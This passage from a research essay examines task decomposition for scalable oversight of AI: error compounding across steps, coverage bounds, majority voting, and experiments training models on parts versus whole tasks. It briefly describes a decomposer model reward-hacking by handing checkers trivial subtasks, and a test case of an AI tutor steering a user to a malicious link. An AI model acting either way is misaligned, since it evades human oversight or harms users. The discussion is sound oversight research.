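The objection is strong against a plan that uses only splitting. It is weaker against a plan that also lets one person do or check some pieces whole, because a piece that is hard to split then causes trouble only if it is too large for one person. A contract, for example, is hard to divide between two people, but one expert can read it in an afternoon. Nobody has measured how common pieces that are both hard to split and too large for one person are in the work that needs oversight.

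### Insight and context

A narrower objection is that insight depends on holding many things in mind at once. Someone who has been quiet for half an hour in a meeting may hear a suggestion they tried last week and explain why it failed. In a tree of sub-questions, each helper answers and leaves, so whatever else they know is lost unless someone thought to ask for it. An engineer struggling with a bridge's foundations may find that the best solution is to move the bridge, which a helper who sees only the foundations can't suggest.

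On one view, a piece of thinking is a proper subproblem when the rest of the work needs only a short message from it, however much effort produced the message. Working out whether a particular bishop move in chess is any good may take a long time, but the result can be as short as "it loses a rook". Thinking about the whole position for an hour is also progress, but it leaves behind dozens of half-formed ideas that nobody could pass on in a sentence.

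The criterion suggests a partial answer to the objection. Much of learning is finding short messages of this kind. A student who has mastered a theorem can use it without repeating the proof, so what once took the student's whole attention becomes a single line. But someone has to compress the material first. Ought mentions a question about field theories in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, and says that someone new to the area probably couldn't learn enough in 15 minutes to answer it well. Helpers with 15 minutes each would have to build up the concepts in written notes, and none of them would understand the subject as a physicist does.

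Models can now take in long texts, so a model working on one piece of a task can often have the rest of the material in its context. This removes much of the difficulty for the model, but it does little for a person who has to judge the piece and can't read everything the model read.

### What splitting did for language models

In an early test by the research group EleutherAI, writing out intermediate steps greatly improved GPT-3's accuracy on a task with an obvious split. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) evaluated nested arithmetic expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. It either answered at once or first wrote out the steps, as in the ten examples in its prompt. In a harder version, each function called the previous one twice, and GPT-3 had to work out which calls to make and then combine the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

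| Levels of nesting | Nested sums, answered at once | Nested sums, in steps | Branching functions, answered at once | Branching functions, split into calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Current models solve such sums easily, but the pattern is still instructive. The steps were not really small, because GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression each time, and deeper nesting made the expression longer. The share of wrong steps rose from 34% at one level of nesting to 80% at three. The results for branching functions are harder to interpret because EleutherAI's published example prompts contain mistakes. One gives f(5) as 5 where the stated formula gives 44, and another has the wrong calls.

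Splitting helped little on MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored 20.8% without steps and 22.5% with them, while guessing would have scored 20%. EleutherAI suggests that the difficulty was in working out the necessary calculations from the words. Word problems don't have the brackets that show where to split a nested sum.

The 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-5-mini (OpenAI has not published its size), and let it choose how to split the tasks. Splitting improved results on long texts and factual searches, but accuracy fell on the 122 test questions where the model had been least confident. People working alone got 35.2% of these right by majority vote, compared with 29.5% when the questions were split.

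The 17 questions about deception account for the entire drop. People working alone got nine of them right, and the split version got none. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split it into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none of them was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On the other 105 questions, people alone got 34 right and the split version got 36.

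Despite that near-tie, results differed widely between kinds of question. Splitting worked for questions that chain several facts, each of which a person can look up separately. On 12 graduate-level science questions, correct answers fell from six to one with splitting. The one success was a chemical synthesis that proceeds reagent by reagent, while most of the failures required the solver to satisfy several constraints at the same time. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini created subtasks for translating each person's statement into symbols but none for working out which statements could be true together, which was the actual puzzle. The samples are small and the participants were not scientists, but Xu and colleagues read the subtasks, and necessary questions were clearly missing.

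### Training a model to split

If poor splits are the problem, a developer could train a model to make better ones. Ought made an early attempt with GPT-2 (at most 1.5 billion parameters). Its system split questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?", looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. Ought reported that about 30% of its answers were correct. For numerical estimates, such as the number of cells in a frog, the model had to learn splits like "volume of the frog divided by volume of a cell". It matched the human split only 15% of the time, though a different split can be just as good. Ought considered this weak evidence that the approach was promising.

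A more recent proposal, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, would use RL to train a "decomposer" model to split a task into subtasks that a weaker model can carry out and that a person, or a model of roughly human ability, can judge. The decomposer earns a reward when the recombined answer is correct. One of the project's central questions is part-to-whole generalization, which is whether a system that behaves as people want on every subtask will also produce a whole answer that they want. The project's listed outputs, a position paper from a 2025 workshop and a talk, include no experimental results, so the question remains open for this proposal.

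The reward is also difficult to assign, because it depends on knowing whether the final answer is correct, and people can't tell this for tasks beyond human scale. The decomposer would have to learn on tasks with known answers and then split other tasks equally well. It might also learn to cheat. A decomposer that can solve f(g("banana")) by itself could send the weaker model the subtask "Write the letters bn". The subtask is easy to judge and the final answer is right, but the person who checked the subtask hasn't supervised the reasoning that produced the answer. Robustness to this sort of reward hacking is the project's other central question.

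Models can learn to split tasks for other purposes. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section learned to write code for dividing long texts, but it was trained to give better answers, not to produce subtasks that a person could use to supervise it.

### Signs that a task will split well

The amount of context each subproblem needs is probably the easiest thing to check before splitting a task. To verify a completed Sudoku, 27 people could each check one row, column or box for repeated digits without seeing the rest of the grid, then report a single word. To judge whether a film review is ironic, every helper might need to read all of it, in which case splitting the task saves nothing. Tasks that depend on this sort of fuzzy overall judgement are especially hard to decide by combining helpers' separate verdicts.

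Splitting a task into small pieces can fail if the pieces interact. Ten independent look-ups need ten helpers. If any two of the ten results might conflict, there are also 45 pairs to compare, and conflicts that appear only among three results add 120 more combinations. Designers can often rule out most of these in advance, as software engineers do when they limit what one part of a program can change in another. They can't count on this for a contract or a security plan, because an attacker will look for a combination that nobody checked.

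Tasks are hardest to split without loss when the right split becomes clear only once someone has the answer. Sudoku avoids this problem because its rules fix the 27 checks before anyone fills in the grid. In the gardening conversation, however, someone would have had to suspect the tutor before asking about the link. A standing instruction to ask whether the assistant is acting suspiciously might have caught that case, and Xu and colleagues propose something similar. It would work for kinds of failure people already know to look for.

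## How error on the parts becomes error on the whole

Even with a perfect split, small mistakes on the parts can add up. In the simplest model, the solver makes a mistake on each step with the same probability e, mistakes on different steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing T steps is then

P(success) = (1 − e)ᵀ

A model that is 99% accurate per step completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

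The same formula has a more encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

T = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. This improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it makes the model as reliable on tasks ten times as long.

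Real error rates are often not constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters), answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, more than half of its runs contained a mistake, compared with the 14% expected at a constant 99% accuracy. Earlier mistakes contributed to later ones. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models became less accurate on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 (size unpublished) completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

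On longer and more realistic tasks, it is hard even to tell whether the error rate changes as the task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. If so, the tasks on which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those on which it succeeds 50% of the time. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate per step on half its tasks and 97% accurate on the rest. Its overall success rate is 48% on tasks of 100 steps and 41% on tasks of 200. The second hundred steps seem much safer than the first, although the error rate within each task stays constant.

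### The coverage bound

The formula also assumes that the error rate on part tasks is the error rate on the steps of a whole task. That is true only if both present the same situations equally often. He and colleagues derive a bound without this assumption, using the following quantities:

- T is the number of steps in the whole task.
- c is a situation, which consists of the skills that the model could correctly apply next, each with its input. In a part task such as f("bnn") there is only one.
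- e(c) is the chance that the model makes a mistake in situation c.
- q(c) is the share of situation c in part training.
- ε is the average error on parts, which is the sum of q(c) × e(c) over all situations.
- μₜ(c) is the chance that the model faces situation c at step t of a whole task, given that it has made no mistake so far.

A whole task can fail only if the model makes a first mistake at some step. The chance of a first mistake at step t is at most the sum of μₜ(c) × e(c) over all situations. Let V(c) be the sum of μₜ(c) over all T steps, which is roughly the number of times a correct solution visits c. Adding up the steps gives

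P(failure) ≤ Σ V(c) × e(c)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(c) brings in the part training:

P(failure) ≤ Σ [V(c) / q(c)] × q(c) × e(c)

The *coverage factor*, C_T(q), is the largest value of V(c) / q(c) for any situation. It is large when whole tasks often lead to a situation that is rare in part training. Replacing every ratio in the sum with the largest one leaves

P(failure) ≤ C_T(q) × ε

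The coverage factor is always at least T, provided the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. The visits V(c) add up to T, because a solution is in exactly one situation at each step, and the shares q(c) add up to 1. The average of V(c)/q(c), weighted by q(c), is therefore T, and the largest ratio can't be smaller than the average. The coverage factor equals T only if part training contains every situation in proportion to how often it occurs in whole tasks.

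Even with ideal coverage, the bound on the failure rate for the whole task is T × ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average error rate per step. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing, whereas independent errors would give a failure rate of 63%. Failure can actually reach the bound because the average error rate doesn't determine how mistakes are distributed across problems. The model could solve 99% of problems if all its mistakes fall in the other 1%, or none if it gets exactly one step wrong in every problem.

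He and colleagues use a case of this second kind to show that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound can be proved without further assumptions. The whole task is to insert the numbers 1 to T into an empty list, one at a time, and part training contains each of these insertions equally often. The model gets every insertion right except the last. Its error on parts is 1/T, the coverage factor is T, and it fails every whole task. As T grows, the error on parts shrinks towards zero while the failure rate stays at 100%. So no accuracy on parts below 100% can guarantee success on tasks of every length.

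With uneven coverage, the same thing can happen in two steps. In f(g(x)), where g deletes vowels and f shrinks runs of a letter, f always receives a string without vowels. Suppose that only 0.1% of part training applies f to such a string, and that the model gets all of those wrong and everything else right. It scores 99.9% on parts and 0% on f(g(x)). The formula for independent errors would give 99.8%. Every whole task includes one step of a kind that makes up a thousandth of part training, so the coverage factor is at least 1,000, and 1,000 times the 0.1% error on parts is 100%.

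Better sampling of the part tasks would expose this flaw. If half of them asked for f on a string without vowels, as half the steps of f(g(x)) do, the same model would score only 50% on parts. But the supervisor has to know which situations arise in whole tasks, and if nobody can do the whole task unaided, learning this may take many attempts at it.

A large coverage factor doesn't mean that a model will fail, since it may handle a rare situation well. But the bound is too optimistic in one respect, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the skill and its input, not on the longer problem around them. The running totals contradict this assumption, since models that answered without reasoning were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when Sinha and colleagues corrected every earlier total.

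### Branches that merge

The bound applies only if part training includes every situation that arises in whole tasks. This is possible for a chain, because exactly one skill is ready at each step. In the earlier example with two branches, however, the model can correctly start either by deleting the vowels of "banana" or by reversing it. Part training never includes a situation in which two skills are ready, because each part task presents one skill with one input.

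For such a situation q(c) is zero, so the ratio V(c) / q(c) has no finite value and the bound no longer holds. A model's record on the part tasks is then no evidence of how well it chooses between them. It could be perfect on every part task and still go wrong whenever it has a choice, for instance by doing the deletion twice and never doing the reversal.

The merge is a milder problem. The function that interlaces the two results receives "bnn" and "ananab", and a supervisor could set that pair as a part task. But pairs produced by two long branches may be rare in part training, which would make the coverage factor large. He and colleagues think both effects contributed to Qwen3-4B's collapse on branching problems.

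The supervisor can close the first gap by adding training tasks in which the model has to choose between several steps that are ready to be done. Having an outside program assemble the parts also closes it, because the program then decides the order.

### From wholes back to parts

In the other direction, good performance on whole tasks can guarantee good performance on parts without any factor of T. If a mistake on the first step always spoils the final answer, the model can't make first-step mistakes more often than it fails whole tasks. He and colleagues turn this into a second bound:

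ε ≤ C₁ × P(failure on whole tasks)

Here C₁ is the largest ratio, across all situations, of a situation's share of the part tasks to the share of whole tasks that start with it. If the two shares are equal for every situation, C₁ is 1, and a model that solves 95% of whole tasks must solve at least 95% of the part tasks.

The assumptions are fairly strong. Each whole task must have a single starting step, every part task must appear as the start of some whole task, and the chance of a mistake must again depend only on the skill and its input. The model must also be unable to recover from a first mistake. The string functions violate this last assumption. A model that wrongly gives g("banana") as "bn" still gets the right answer to f(g("banana")), because f would have removed the second "n". And if every whole task has the form f(g(x)), the bound covers only g, since f never comes first. The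 result therefore supports the idea that training on whole tasks also teaches the parts, but mainly when the whole tasks start in many different ways.

### Learners that leave the expert's path

A related problem arises in imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's errors can compound because its own actions determine which situations it faces next. A learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, not Tε.

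A model that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver will rarely see a car with two wheels on the grass. A single slip can put the model there, and since it has never seen how to get back, it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive. If its error rate is ε per step on the situations in the recordings, the chance of a slip somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. Each slip can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem that comes close to this bound. The learner has an error rate of ε when it is given the correct previous output. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the formula for that problem gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps if ε is 1%.

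The coverage bound from He and colleagues counts a task as failed after one mistake, so what the model does afterwards doesn't matter. Ross and Bagnell's T²ε counts all the mistakes, so the situations that follow a mistake matter a great deal. Their learner also has the advantage of having seen the expert's complete runs, which contain every situation on the correct path about as often as it occurs there. Training on parts can leave some of those situations out.

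Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, in which the model performs the task itself. The expert then labels each situation the model reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the model trains on these labels together with the old ones. After enough rounds, the training data include the model's typical mistakes. If the expert could recover from any single wrong action with at most u extra error, the total extra error is at most about uTε, which is much smaller than T²ε when recovery is easy. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

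Iterated amplification partly does what DAgger does, because the model that imitates the overseer is repeatedly trained on the current, imperfect sub-answers. But DAgger needs an expert who knows what to do in odd situations. A person who can check ordinary steps of a proof or a security review may not know how to rescue one that has gone wrong in an unfamiliar way.

Later theory shows that quadratic growth is not inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners that train by raising the probability they assign to the expert's actions, as language models do with text. If the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and the total reward it can earn is fixed, then the number of expert runs it needs need not grow with their length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game,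 longer tasks were no harder to imitate.

The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert. This assumption could easily fail, for example if the expert acts on information that the model doesn't have. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it fails, the guarantee for any method that trains by adding up a loss over single steps can worsen in proportion to the length of the task, compared with the best model the learner could have found. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but the method that does takes too much computation to be practical.

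Neither result helps much with training on parts, because both require recordings of an expert doing the whole task. If people could produce those recordings for a task beyond human scale, they would have little need to split it into parts.

### Voting on each step

The best reply to these pessimistic calculations is that errors don't have to accumulate. Computer memory and communication networks occasionally flip a bit, and engineers have made them reliable by adding error correction. The simplest version for a language model is to ask three times and take the majority answer. If the three answers are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

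P(wrong majority) = 3e² − 2e³

With e = 1%, this is about 0.03%. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%, for three times the cost.

A majority of three is not enough for a million steps, since it would still produce about 300 mistakes. The Towers of Hanoi system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins is

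P(correct step) = 1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))ᵏ)

The puzzle had 20 discs and took 1,048,575 moves. With an error rate of 1%, a required lead of three votes would give only a 34% chance of getting every move right, but a lead of four would give 99%. The lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

Splitting the task finely is essential for voting to work. A finer split creates more places for errors, but it also reduces the computation that voting needs. If each move has a 1% error rate, two attempts at a single move usually agree, but two attempts at a thousand moves almost never agree completely, so there would be no winner. The expected computation for voting rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

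The system used gpt-4.1-mini (size unpublished) and required a lead of three votes. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the discs, and returned one move and the new positions. A program discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, such as one that omitted or repeated any of the 20 discs. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

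This is strong evidence that an unreliable model can carry out an extremely long plan, but people wrote the plan, divided the task and set the format of every message. In a smaller experiment, the same researchers had gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems itself. They used votes to choose the splits, the answers to the smallest pieces and the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Voting can therefore also correct some mistakes in splitting and combining, at least when right and wrong splits are easy to tell apart.

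### Mistakes that votes share

Voting acts on each situation separately. With enough votes, e(c) falls towards 0 where the model's most common answer is right and rises towards 1 where it is wrong. The average accuracy on parts then matters much less than whether the whole task includes even one situation where the model usually errs. The model that always gets f wrong on strings without vowels would still score 0% on f(g(x)) after a thousand votes per step.

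Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps, with random slips on 0.9% and a firm misconception on the other 0.1%. Voting can remove the slips, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from about 37% to about 90%, but more votes won't raise it further. If all the errors come from misconceptions, the chance stays at about 37%.

The million-step run nearly had this problem. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes before the correct answer won. Several answers gave disc 14 as the top disc on its peg when it was at the bottom, because the model had read the list of discs from the wrong end. Across the whole run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors, and the researchers think this may have been critical to their success.

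In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the same approach failed on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue pieces stand in a row, with one empty space between the two colors, and the colors have to change sides. The prompt contained a correct strategy. The table gives the share of puzzles that GPT-5.2 (size unpublished, with little reasoning per call) solved completely.

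| Pieces per side | Moves | Voting on single moves | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Voting on single moves nearly always worked with 16 pieces per side and never with 15, whereas small independent errors would have made the longer puzzle harder. Most moves had almost no errors, but more than half of the answers were wrong at a few positions in the 15-piece puzzle. In the examples that Pushkin and Abbé examined, GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra piece to a long run of identical ones.

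The last column shows their solution. When the answers for a single move disagree, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before it, and the vote combines both sets of predictions. GPT-5.2 often got a move wrong when its answer started with that move, but right when its answer started from an earlier position. The method used about five times as much text as voting on single moves, and about 21 times as much for the largest puzzle. It also makes the steps less isolated from each other. A split can evidently be too fine, because a step that is unreliable by itself may be easy in the context of its neighbours.

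A program that counted the pieces would have rejected these wrong boards. Few tasks have such a simple check, and Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspicious answers would catch the model's confident mistakes.

They also found that different models struggled with largely different positions, so mixing models in the vote may help. The evidence is less encouraging for questions of knowledge and judgement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they have the same developer or architecture, and also if they are individually more accurate.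 So although more accurate models make fewer mistakes, voting may correct a smaller share of them.

A standard formula shows how much a correlation costs. If the errors of n estimates have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty of their answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. For votes between two options, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that correlated voters leave some error that extra votes can't remove, and that perfectly correlated voters bring no gain.

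The puzzles and the legal questions probably differ in where the mistakes come from. Miscounting a row of identical pieces is specific to a particular model, whereas a tempting wrong answer about the law can mislead many models at once. Judging the risk of bias in a medical trial seems closer to the legal questions, so voting will probably correct fewer of the errors there than it did in the Towers of Hanoi.

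## Experiments that train on parts and test on wholes

The coverage bound shows that a model can be accurate on part tasks and still fail whole tasks, but not how often this happens with real models. A direct test is to make two copies of a model, train one on parts and the other on whole tasks, and then give both the same whole tasks. Yuan and colleagues ran this test with string functions, and He and colleagues ran it with operations on stored data. In both, the copy trained on parts made little progress on whole tasks. Other results are more mixed, and in one experiment a model trained only on parts solved 96% of the whole tasks.

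### String functions

Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B all 25 functions. They gave the model the code of one function and a short string, and asked it to work out the function's output. They kept the correct solutions and fine-tuned the model on these roughly 116,000 examples, with the code deleted from the questions so that the model had to remember what a function such as `func_16` does.

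The next stage was RL with an outcome reward. One copy practised single functions, another pairs, and a third a mixture, with 50,000 problems for each. This stage used some of the functions, and the test used the others. A copy that practised pairs had therefore never seen the test functions combined and couldn't succeed by memorising combinations.

The copy trained on single functions reached about 90% on them, but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. The copy trained on pairs solved 64% of new pairs, just under 30% of triples and about 15% of problems with four functions, although none of its training problems combined more than two.

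Ordinary accumulation of errors can't explain the first copy's failure. A model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, should get 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right.

Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to the triples by type of mistake. For the copy trained on single functions, the two main mistakes were ignoring the composition and misreading how the functions fit together. One simpler problem was to interlace the strings "vptqj" and "nar", delete the vowels from "xbh", and join the two results end to end. The copy interlaced the strings correctly, giving "vnpatrqj", but then deleted vowels from this result instead of from "xbh". It could apply both functions but connected them wrongly, so the mistake was in ψ rather than in a skill.

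The copy trained on pairs never ignored the composition. Most of its remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function. Some of these may have occurred because training didn't cover long enough strings. One function doubles every letter, so a ten-letter string reaches the next function with twenty letters, but the model had learned the functions on strings of 3 to 10 letters.

RL on pairs seems to have done more than make the model more consistent at something it could already do now and then. The researchers gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On problems with five functions, the lead of the copy trained on the mixture over the model from before RL grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If RL had only made existing successes more frequent, extra attempts should have closed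 the gap. The copy trained on single functions did about as well as the model from before RL however many attempts it had.

But training on whole tasks was not enough by itself. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, over several rounds. It got only 15% of new pairs right and never more than 2.6% of triples. This kind of fine-tuning discards failed attempts, while RL makes them less likely, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers tried only one fine-tuning recipe, so the result is weaker evidence about supervised fine-tuning in general.

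### From strings to arithmetic

Tasks beyond human scale have no known answers, so it would help if a model could learn to combine parts on one kind of task and then combine them on another. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game where the player must reach a target using each given number at most once. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14.

They fine-tuned a model on both the string functions and the basic skills of Countdown, then gave it RL on strings alone. On Countdown problems with three numbers, the results were:

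- about 17% without any RL
- about 20% after RL on single string functions
- 35% after RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs

A model that had practised combining strings but had no training on Countdown failed completely, so the ability to combine transferred only to a task whose parts the model already knew. On Countdown problems with four numbers, the best model solved only about 6%.

The result is encouraging, but what carried over may be quite general, such as the habit of continuing until every element of the question has been used. Countdown also has no part task as simple as a single string function, because its smallest problem already uses two numbers.

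### Chains and branches of data operations

He and colleagues used data structures such as lists and trees, which are ways of organising stored values. A part task is one operation on a structure, and a whole task is a series of operations after which the model reports only the final state. For example, a model might start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from 0, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3] and finally [2, 5, 4, 3].

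Both copies were trained by RL for 30 steps on problems of size 5 to 10, then tested on problems up to size 30. A whole task of size n starts with n stored items and has n operations. The main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The tasks had three levels of difficulty.

At the lowest level, the model repeats one skill, insertion, in five kinds of structure. Training on single insertions improved the model's performance on single insertions but helped only marginally on long series. Training on series improved both.

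The middle level mixes insertions with deletions, so the model has to switch between skills. At this level, training on single operations gave little or no benefit on whole tasks, however many switches a problem contained. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

The highest level has branches that merge. The task is to build a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list of numbers in half and records a few facts about every piece, including the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in it. In the list 2, −1, 3, −4, the best run in the left half sums to 2 and the best in the right half to 3. But the best run in the full list crosses the middle and sums to 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. To find it, the model adds the best run that ends where the left half ends (2 − 1 = 1) to the best run that starts where the right half starts (3). In a whole task, the model must work out the facts about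 both halves itself before merging them.

At this level, Qwen3-4B trained on parts scored almost zero on long problems, even though it was nearly perfect on the single skills. The copy trained on whole tasks did much better, but its score also dropped sharply as the problems got longer.

He and colleagues call this an asymmetry. Training on whole tasks improved performance on the parts about as much as training on the parts did, while training on the parts did little for performance on whole tasks. Training on whole tasks has limits, though. A model that had practised building ordinary search trees improved only slightly on a two-dimensional version that needs an additional skill, and practising that version directly helped much more.

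The training method mattered here too. Supervised fine-tuning on program-written worked solutions to whole tasks gave good results on problems of the trained size but much worse results on larger ones. Performance dropped less with RL on whole tasks.

A pilot study trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on a task closer to practical work, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software tools. One copy trained on 300 requests that need one call and the other on 300 that need several, and the asymmetry appeared again. But in many of the multi-call requests, such as one for the weather in several cities, no call needs another's output, so the model can't fail by passing results between calls incorrectly. The copy trained on single calls may simply have learned to stop after one.

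### Mathematical skills that don't form a chain

In a third experiment, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used programs to generate mathematics problems, with each type needing one particular strategy. It trained Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) with RL only on separate skills, using 500 problems for each of two, then tested it on problems that need both, which is harder than chaining.

In one case, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

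x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. RL did not improve performance on these problems. Sun and colleagues report results for five combinations of skills, and in most of them the gain was about 6 percentage points or less, even where the separate skills had improved greatly. For example, accuracy on one kind of geometry problem rose nearly 70 points from 13%.

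These failures differ from the failures on strings because the solver of the polynomial problem has to see that an idea about numbers also applies to polynomials. Finding a common divisor of two whole numbers and passing it to a root-finder does not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose such combinations to exclude problems that only require applying one skill after another. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks with a clear dependency graph, but stronger evidence about tasks whose list of parts omits a crucial step, like the logic puzzles that GPT-5-mini split badly in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

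Two combinations were exceptions. The table shows accuracy on the combined problems before and after RL on different pairs of skills.

| Skills practised | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating polygons, matching letter patterns | 5% | 20% |
| Same, with the pattern skill replaced | 5% | 10% |
| Same, with the polygon skill replaced | 5% | 7% |
| Same, with both skills replaced | 5% | 2% |
| Shuffling letters, finding the rank of a matrix | 30% | 38% |
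| Same, with the shuffling skill replaced | 30% | 35% |
| Same, with the matrix skill replaced | 30% | 29% |
| Same, with both skills replaced | 30% | 12% |

The original pair did best both times, as one would expect if the model was combining what it had practised. But each test had only 20 to 50 problems, so a gain of 15 points means three to eight more problems solved. Sun and colleagues also picked these two combinations for closer study because they had shown the largest gains, so some of the gain is probably luck.

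Yuan and colleagues suggest that *OMEGA* found so little transfer because its training never rewarded the model for combining skills. Their own results fit this explanation, but *OMEGA* can't test it because no copy of the model was trained on combined problems.

### Robots

Part training also transfers poorly when the parts are physical tasks. *ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some part tasks test a physical skill, such as pouring coffee beans or standing a bottle upright. Others test one element of an instruction, such as colour, size or number, using a simple movement. The researchers recorded 100 human demonstrations of each part task and trained each policy to imitate all 15 part tasks for a given robot. The test then included new combinations of these parts, such as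 stacking the smallest red cube on the green one.

The best policy was Pi0.5. The table gives its results, in per cent, on a one-armed robot and a two-armed robot. Partial progress is the share of a task's intermediate goals, such as choosing the right object, that the robot reached.

| Measure | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, physical skills | 46.2 | 45.0 |
| Full success, elements of instructions | 94.3 | 71.4 |
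| Full success, combinations | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Partial progress, skills used in the combinations | 83.3 | 79.5 |
| Partial progress, combinations | 30.4 | 42.6 |

Partial progress fell sharply between single skills and combinations, from 83% to 30% with one arm and from 80% to 43% with two. The success rate of about 16% on combinations counts only full success, so it can't be compared directly with the partial progress of about 80% on single skills.

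Some of this drop comes from weak parts. A typical combination needs one physical skill and two elements of an instruction. If each failed independently at its average rate, full success would be about 41% with one arm (0.462 × 0.943²) and 23% with two (0.45 × 0.714²). These estimates are rough because the physical skills vary widely in difficulty. The two-arm result of 16.7% isn't far below 23%, so weak parts may account for most of the failures there. The one-arm result is too far below 41% for weak parts to be the likely explanation.

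Wu, Wei and colleagues attribute more of the failure to composition, 74% with one arm and 57% with two. Their measure compares partial progress on a combination with the average partial progress on its parts. If three skills each succeed 80% of the time and fail independently, their average is 80%, but all three succeed together only 51% of the time. So the measure probably counts some ordinary accumulation of errors as a failure to compose.

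Like *OMEGA*, *ATOM-Bench* did not train a model on combined tasks, so it shows that training on parts left a large gap, but not whether demonstrations of such tasks would have closed it.

### When training on parts was enough

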